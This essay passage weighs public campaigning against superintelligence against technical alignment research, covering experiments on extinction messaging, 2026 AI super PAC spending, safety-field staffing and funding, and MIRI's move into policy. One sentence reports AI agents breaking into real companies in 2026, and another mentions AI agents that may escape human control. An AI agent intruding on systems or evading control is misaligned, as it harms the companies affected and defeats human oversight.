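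These critics argue that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people AI is already hurting, and that it helps the AI companies. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that a chief executive who says a product could destroy civilisation is also telling investors how powerful it is. They think protesters unintentionally reinforce that message when they treat "AI" as a single being with a will of its own. They also argue that a law against "AI" in general must fail because the word covers so many different technologies, and that using the word hides the people and companies responsible for each one.

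The point about definitions is a good reason to write laws about particular things, such as training runs above a set size. The claim about advertising is partly right, since investors did not desert Anthropic when it called its own models dangerous. But Leading the Future spent millions of dollars opposing a candidate who wanted safety laws, which it would not have done if the whole industry thought such warnings were good for business. Luccioni and LaCroix also complain, much as campaigners for a ban do, that executives warn of catastrophe while asking for more money, more electricity and weaker environmental rules.

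### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

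Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating compared with the control group's.

| What people rated | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second experiment (3,000) | Third experiment (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
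| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, the figures for immediate harm would have fallen. Only one did, the −0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

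A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, used the result to argue that one worry about AI tends to add to another. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one of the five increases in the rows for immediate harm, the 0.18 in the first experiment, remained significant after the correction.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but a minister with one free hour or a foundation with one grant to make has to choose between them. So the critics' complaint about money and officials' time could still be right, although their complaint about public opinion looks wrong.

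### What moves people to act

Warnings about extinction may also fail by persuading people without getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and care most about things that resemble their own experience. They point out that hardly anyone searched the web for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

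They themselves want to mobilise the public, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. It also appeared before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies and gave people a concrete example of losing control. But if they are right, a campaign against superintelligence can recruit more people by talking about children and jobs, though those people may be satisfied with age limits on chatbots or payments to workers who lose their jobs, neither of which would change when superintelligence is built.

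*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes about AI, ranging from school grades to data centres, gives some support to their view. Pi and colleagues found that results depended partly on whether people could point to a tangible harm and show who had caused it. Coalitions and publicity also mattered. Successes were often partial or reversible. The study covered only well-documented disputes in which people made specific demands, so it can't show how often such efforts succeed.

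### Does an extreme group help a moderate one?

The student of 2010 assumed that people judge a whole cause by its strangest advocates. But people might instead compare the advocates with one another, so that an extreme group makes a moderate one look reasonable. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the extreme group raises support for the moderate one and negative if it lowers that support.

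Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group changes support for moderates in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. They also saw the moderates as less extreme by comparison and identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

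Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) later studied a real protest. They surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. The change was small, and the protest may not have caused all of it, because the study had no control group and a United Nations climate summit was also in the news that month.

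Nobody seems to have published a similar test on AI groups. If the results carry over, MIRI's call for a worldwide halt may do less for moderates than people expect, because MIRI has radical aims but pursues them through books, draft treaties and meetings with officials. A few opponents of AI have used more extreme methods. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Mila's founder, Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists to call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Attacks like these might make his proposals look moderate, but they might also frighten scientists who would otherwise speak out. The experiments measured the opinions of the public, so they provide little evidence of how scientists would react.

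### From Steve Bannon to the trade unions

Campaigns about AI can attract a broad alliance, as did the declaration that the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate in March 2026. According to Dawn, the signatories included the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the progressive group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The quarrel over present harms does not stop everyone from cooperating, since Bengio signed and so did Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a well-known critic of the harm AI companies do now.

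The declaration's principles include keeping people in charge of AI and preventing concentrations of power. It also demands that companies label AI-generated content and that no AI system ever become a legal person. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, presented superintelligence as a machine that could replace every human job, which gives unions a reason to oppose superintelligence even if their members don't expect it to cause extinction. The institute spent $8 million on advertisements in five states.

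People agree more easily on principles than on candidates or slogans. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* described several quarrels that spring. At a London protest that a left-wing group had organised with the campaign group PauseAI, a programmer who feared extinction found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and did not want to support a general attack on big technology companies. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee, but a political group led by an AI safety advocate backed Foushee, who narrowly won. Safety campaigners therefore helped defeat an ally of Sanders, who six months later would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.

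Opponents of data centres can bring far more people to a meeting than AI safety groups can. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than a hundred spoke against a proposed data centre, and the meeting continued past two in the morning. Six months later, the largest AI safety protest in American history drew about 200.

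Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water. Understanding AI and some safety advocates say people greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use compared with farms and factories. A safety group that repeats claims about heavy water use may lose credibility with experts, and one that corrects them may annoy residents. Moving a data centre to another county would also satisfy the residents but not the safety group.

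### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the November elections. Public First wants stricter regulation, and Anthropic is one of its main backers. Leading the Future wants a light national framework. The figures in the table come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried.

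| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59 per cent) | 41 (85 per cent) |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Two of Leading the Future's 48 races still had no declared winner at the time. Public First supplied its own spending figure. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker's total for AI super PACs of only $79 million across 68 seats.

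Leading the Future's higher success rate is very weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance, it can expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money changes nothing. Giving to near-certain winners may still make them more willing to meet the group's lobbyists, but the number of victories doesn't measure that.

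A count of seats also doesn't show how much was spent on each. In *Election results*, White looked at the primaries for 88 seats, treating the super PACs of the AI and cryptocurrency industries as one group. They got the result they wanted in 80 seats, or 91 per cent, but only 72 per cent of their money was on the winning side, so they spent more per seat on average where they lost.

The national swing against Republicans also makes the effect of AI money hard to measure. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that voters in 2026 were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost. Leading the Future's groups spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".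 She lost, but Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas and Ohio, where other issues and other donors mattered more. To isolate the effect of AI money, researchers would need to compare similar candidates with and without it, or show advertisements in randomly chosen areas.

The national swing between parties doesn't affect primaries, because the candidates belong to the same party. The most expensive AI contest was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, came second to Micah Lasher despite Public First's support. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters had not rejected the policy, even though Leading the Future could claim a victory.

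The victory may even have hurt Leading the Future. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given it $25 million but withdrew a planned second gift of the same size after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The group also spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed.

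Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado and will bring that expertise to Congress. But Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that a bill to regulate AI needs 60 votes in the Senate, and ten friendly members of Congress fall far short of that.

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. That should worry politicians who want to be seen as friends of the industry. But voters worried about their jobs, children or electricity bills would give the same answer as voters worried about extinction. The question also doesn't show how many people chose a candidate because of AI. In the June 2025 survey of five countries by Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

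### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

American voters have not clearly divided by party over AI. In 2026, restrictions on data centres passed in both Republican and Democratic areas. Conservatives may have started out more suspicious of AI, as the 2021 paper *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* suggests.

Politicians are further apart than the public. Trump has promised never to stifle AI, and the sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence want Democrats to make it a priority. Dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against the technology companies. But some prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis, also want restrictions, and both super PAC networks support candidates from both parties. Voters often adopt their party leaders' views on subjects they know little about, so the public could still divide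 if the leaders do.

Campaigners for a ban would probably lose the most if the issue divided the parties, though the division might help them at first. A party that adopts a cause can put it on the agenda quickly, whereas a cause with a few supporters in each party may never get a vote. But unless one party holds 60 Senate seats, a ban needs support from both, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators who vote. If one party did force a ban through, the same Senate rules would make it hard to repeal, but a hostile president could appoint officials who barely enforced it. Other governments would also have less reason to stop their own projects if they expected the American ban to collapse after the next election.

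Companies that want to control the pace of AI from inside the industry have to work with whoever is president. Anthropic's money helped Public First support candidates from both parties, but if most of the winners are Democrats, a Republican administration may treat Anthropic's safety proposals as opposition politics. The administration could then refuse the legal permission that competitors need before they agree to slow down together. Outside evaluators would have the same problem if one party came to see them as working for the other.

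Alignment research needs fewer political allies, since private donors and companies can pay for much of it. It would still suffer if a new government closed a public institute or cancelled grants because its opponents had started them. Staying out of elections doesn't fully protect researchers from this, because politicians may not distinguish them from campaigners who use the same arguments.

Supporters of faster AI development could also lose allies they need. A national framework that overrides state laws needs 60 votes in the Senate too, so Leading the Future can't get one passed with Republican votes alone. If Democrats decide that opposing the AI industry wins elections, companies may face strict laws in Democratic states with no national law to override them.

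## How to divide money and people between research and campaigning

Far more people do technical research on AI safety than campaign about it, though nobody has an exact count of either. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy research and advocacy. These totals add up guesses of how many people work on safety at each of about 120 organisations, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The groups labelled as advocacy have 79 staff in total, so there are about eight technical researchers and five other non-technical staff for every advocate.

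These figures are rough. The labels apply to whole organisations, so a lobbyist at a policy institute doesn't count as an advocate, while a forecaster at the AI Futures Project does. The list leaves out trade unions and opponents of data centres, and probably misses many researchers. One reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising, and suggested the true numbers might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

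### The money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) follows thirteen large funders. Manifund, a website where donors pay for safety projects, took some of its figures from grant databases, funders' announcements, job advertisements and private messages, and estimated the rest.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
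| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| All thirteen | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is especially uncertain, because the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November.

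Manifund doesn't separate research from campaigning, but the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, mostly supports research and training. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Spending on campaigns was much smaller until the 2026 elections, when Public First alone spent more than $63 million.

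The Counterfactual, a newsletter, argued in 2026 that donors should put billions into media and politics because safety research cannot absorb that much. The field has only a few thousand people and too few staff to judge grants, whereas film studios, advertisers and election campaigns already know how to spend large sums. But Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025, so research can evidently absorb more than the newsletter assumed. It is unclear whether the extra money will produce useful results, but the same is true of money spent on media. The newsletter calculated that *The AI Doc*, a well-reviewed documentary with an Oscar-winning director, sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States.

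### Three researchers for every advocate

*An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that American AI policy has too few advocates relative to researchers. Its author, who worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The author used job titles from public websites and LinkedIn, and split managers' time between the two kinds of work. The count excludes government employees and the author's own ten colleagues, who were about to run out of funding. It is hard to check because the author did not publish the list of names.

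The researchers in this count study laws, treaties and company policies. The author excluded people working on technical alignment, so the ratio doesn't show that too many people are trying to make AI safe.

The author argues that policy research helps only if someone uses it to persuade officials, so when few people are doing that, a researcher would achieve more by joining them. The author ranks work by its distance from a law that changes what companies do. Persuading legislators is one step away, drafting a bill is two, commenting on somebody else's proposal is three and general theory is four. Much of the research is three or four steps away, while many congressional offices lack basic information. In April 2025, the director of one member's district office asked the author for material explaining what a data centre is.

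Alignment research doesn't fit this ranking. A researcher who finds a way to make a superintelligence safe brings the safety date forward even if no legislator reads the paper. However, companies still have to adopt the method.

One objection to the count is that many researchers also meet officials. The author responded by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. Under those assumptions, there are still nearly three researchers for each advocate.

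A better objection is that a paper, unlike a surveyor, can serve any number of people at once and remain useful for years, so the best ratio of advocates to researchers depends on how quickly extra research stops helping. The author describes the value of policy work as the quality of the ideas times the power of the advocacy. If each factor grows in proportion to the number of people working on it, the best division of these 258 people is half and half, which would produce about 48 per cent more value than the present division. Three advocates for every researcher would be best only if doubling the number of researchers improved the ideas by about a quarter. The formula gives a good reason to move some people into advocacy, but justifying more advocates than researchers requires a further assumption.

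Others reply that nobody yet knows which policies would help. The author thinks we know enough to support modest rules, such as making a developer consult an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. That is reasonable, but whether a worldwide halt would help depends on overhang, inspections and rival states, which people are still studying. Advocates need more research to support more drastic policies.

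### An invented example

Some invented numbers can illustrate the choice between campaigning and alignment research. Suppose making superintelligence safe takes 10,000 researcher-years, 1,000 people are working on it, and superintelligence is 5 years away. The work will take them 10 years, so they will finish 5 years late.

If 100 of them leave to campaign, the other 900 need 11.1 years. The move narrows the gap only if the campaigners delay superintelligence by more than 1.1 years, and closing the gap would take a delay of 6.1 years. Because both dates are uncertain, a delay between 1.1 and 6.1 years would still improve the chance that the safety work is finished before superintelligence arrives.

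Moving the next hundred people, from 900 researchers to 800, adds another 1.4 years, which is more than the first hundred added. Moving half of the original thousand would double the time to 20 years. The table shows how other assumptions change the result for the first hundred.

| Assumption | Research time if nobody moves | Research time if 100 people move | Delay needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
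| As above | 10 years | 11.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Half of the 10 years is work that extra people can't speed up | 10 years | 10.6 years | 0.6 years |
| The 100 who leave were doing 30 per cent of the work | 10 years | 14.3 years | 4.3 years |
| The number of researchers grows by 21 per cent a year | 5.6 years | 6.0 years | 0.4 years |
| The campaign quickly wins funding for 200 more researchers | 10 years | 9.1 years | None |
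| Each year of delay slows research by half a year (*k* = 0.5) | 10 years | 11.1 years before the delay | 2.2 years |

If extra people can't speed up any of the research, moving the hundred people to campaigning doesn't slow the research, and only a delay to superintelligence can close the gap. The fourth row uses the growth rate that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found for technical staff. If the field kept growing that fast and newcomers were as productive as everyone else, researchers would finish only seven months late without any campaign. So recruiting can matter more than how a field divides its current staff. But both conditions are doubtful, because new researchers need training and senior people to supervise them.

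A campaign might also backfire. Suppose it either delays superintelligence by three years or, by provoking a race, brings it forward by one. The expected delay is more than 1.1 years only if the campaign's chance of success is above about 53 per cent. Funders already worry about this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, invited nine outside organisations in 2026 to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants that might do harm as well as good.

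Finally, researchers may be bad at politics. If 100 professional campaigners could add three years and researchers were a third as effective, 100 researchers who switched to campaigning would add only one year, which would not make up for the research lost. Hiring 33 professionals instead would also add about a year and leave every researcher at work. A field with plenty of money and few experienced researchers should therefore look for campaigners outside the field first.

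### Where the two compete

Research and campaigning compete most directly for money from a few very rich donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026 and is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grants for the year. He could have put any of this into alignment research. But the gift to MIRI is about 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so it probably displaces little research at present.

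Senior people's time is harder to replace. An experienced alignment researcher who spends a week briefing senators can't supervise new researchers that week, and money can't quickly produce another person with the same knowledge. Small organisations have this problem even within campaigning. MIRI's chief executive, president and governance researchers have held most of its meetings with policymakers, which leaves them less time to write the proposals they discuss.

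Researchers who campaign may also lose some of their independence, or appear to. If a group has spent years telling the public that a certain kind of AI is deadly, its staff will find it awkward to publish a result suggesting otherwise, and readers will wonder whether they would publish it. Companies could use an evaluator's political work as an excuse to keep the evaluator out of their laboratories. The easiest remedy is to put researchers and campaigners in separate organisations, though both may still depend on the same donors.

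Donors also have conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, and said in October 2026 that it would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. It wants its policy grants to stay independent of any financial interest in the companies those policies would affect.

### Where they help each other

Researchers can supply the evidence campaigners need. A senator who hears that AI agents may escape human control will ask whether any have, and an experiment or incident report is a better answer than a forecast. Researchers can also work out whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, a question the negotiators of any treaty would have to settle.

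Politics can also pay for research. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has about 50 technical staff in the 2025 count, more than any other organisation listed. Some of them would have worked on safety anyway, so the institute has added fewer than 50 people to the field. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, which has since grown to more than £27 million with contributions from companies and charities. Campaigners who win such public money can replace some or all of the research they gave up, as in the fifth row of the table.

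A successful campaign gives alignment researchers more time, but they can use it only if enough of them are still doing research. If they all left to campaign for a ten-year pause and won it, the field would have to train new people before it could make much progress.

### What the change cost MIRI

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and started moving to communications and policy in 2023. It was already small. Roko (2024), a LessWrong contributor, found that it had 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022 and about $20 million in assets.

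MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which outside auditors approved in July 2026, show how its spending changed.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Outreach | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.5 million | $2.1 million |
| Total | $6.5 million | $7.7 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $15.2 million | $12.4 million |

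Advertising alone rose from $250 to $350,309. Alignment research has fallen more since 2020 than the table shows, because MIRI counts most of its policy work as research. MIRI now does only a little technical alignment research.

The change was slow as well as expensive. MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million that year and at most $7 million the next, and went over both figures. It spent much of 2024 hiring and training staff and moving to a larger office. A reader of its review of that year complained that it contained barely any details of what the institute had done. The field may have only a few years, and a year of preparation would use up a large part of them.

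By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven people in communications and a separate team working on policy. MIRI (2025) listed the results, including the draft treaty and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI acknowledged it was unclear how much of this would turn into action.

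MIRI had also worried that donors who had supported its research would not pay for campaigning. Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 155 returning donors gave 62 per cent of the individual donations and 195 new ones gave the rest. Many old supporters were therefore willing to fund the campaign, and it attracted some new ones. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave his $10 million. These gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it now has enough for at least two years, but most of the new money came from one donor, Moskovitz.

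The loss to alignment research was probably small. If 10 of the 1,000 researchers in the invented example left, the rest would need about five weeks longer, so the ten would only have to delay superintelligence by five weeks to make up for leaving. MIRI's leaders thought their own research had largely failed, which makes the loss smaller still. But five weeks is a long delay for ten people to achieve, and so far nobody can point to a law or treaty that has delayed superintelligence by that much.

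MIRI's legal status also restricts its campaigning. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may make up only a limited part of its work. Charities can choose to follow a fixed limit on lobbying spending, which would be about $530,000 a year for a charity with MIRI's 2025 budget. Such a charity could spend at most a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill.

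Under these limits, MIRI can warn the public about superintelligence and explain to officials how a treaty could work, but it can't spend most of its budget on getting a particular bill passed. Other kinds of non-profit, some of which MIRI works with, can lobby without such a limit, but their donors generally get no tax deduction.
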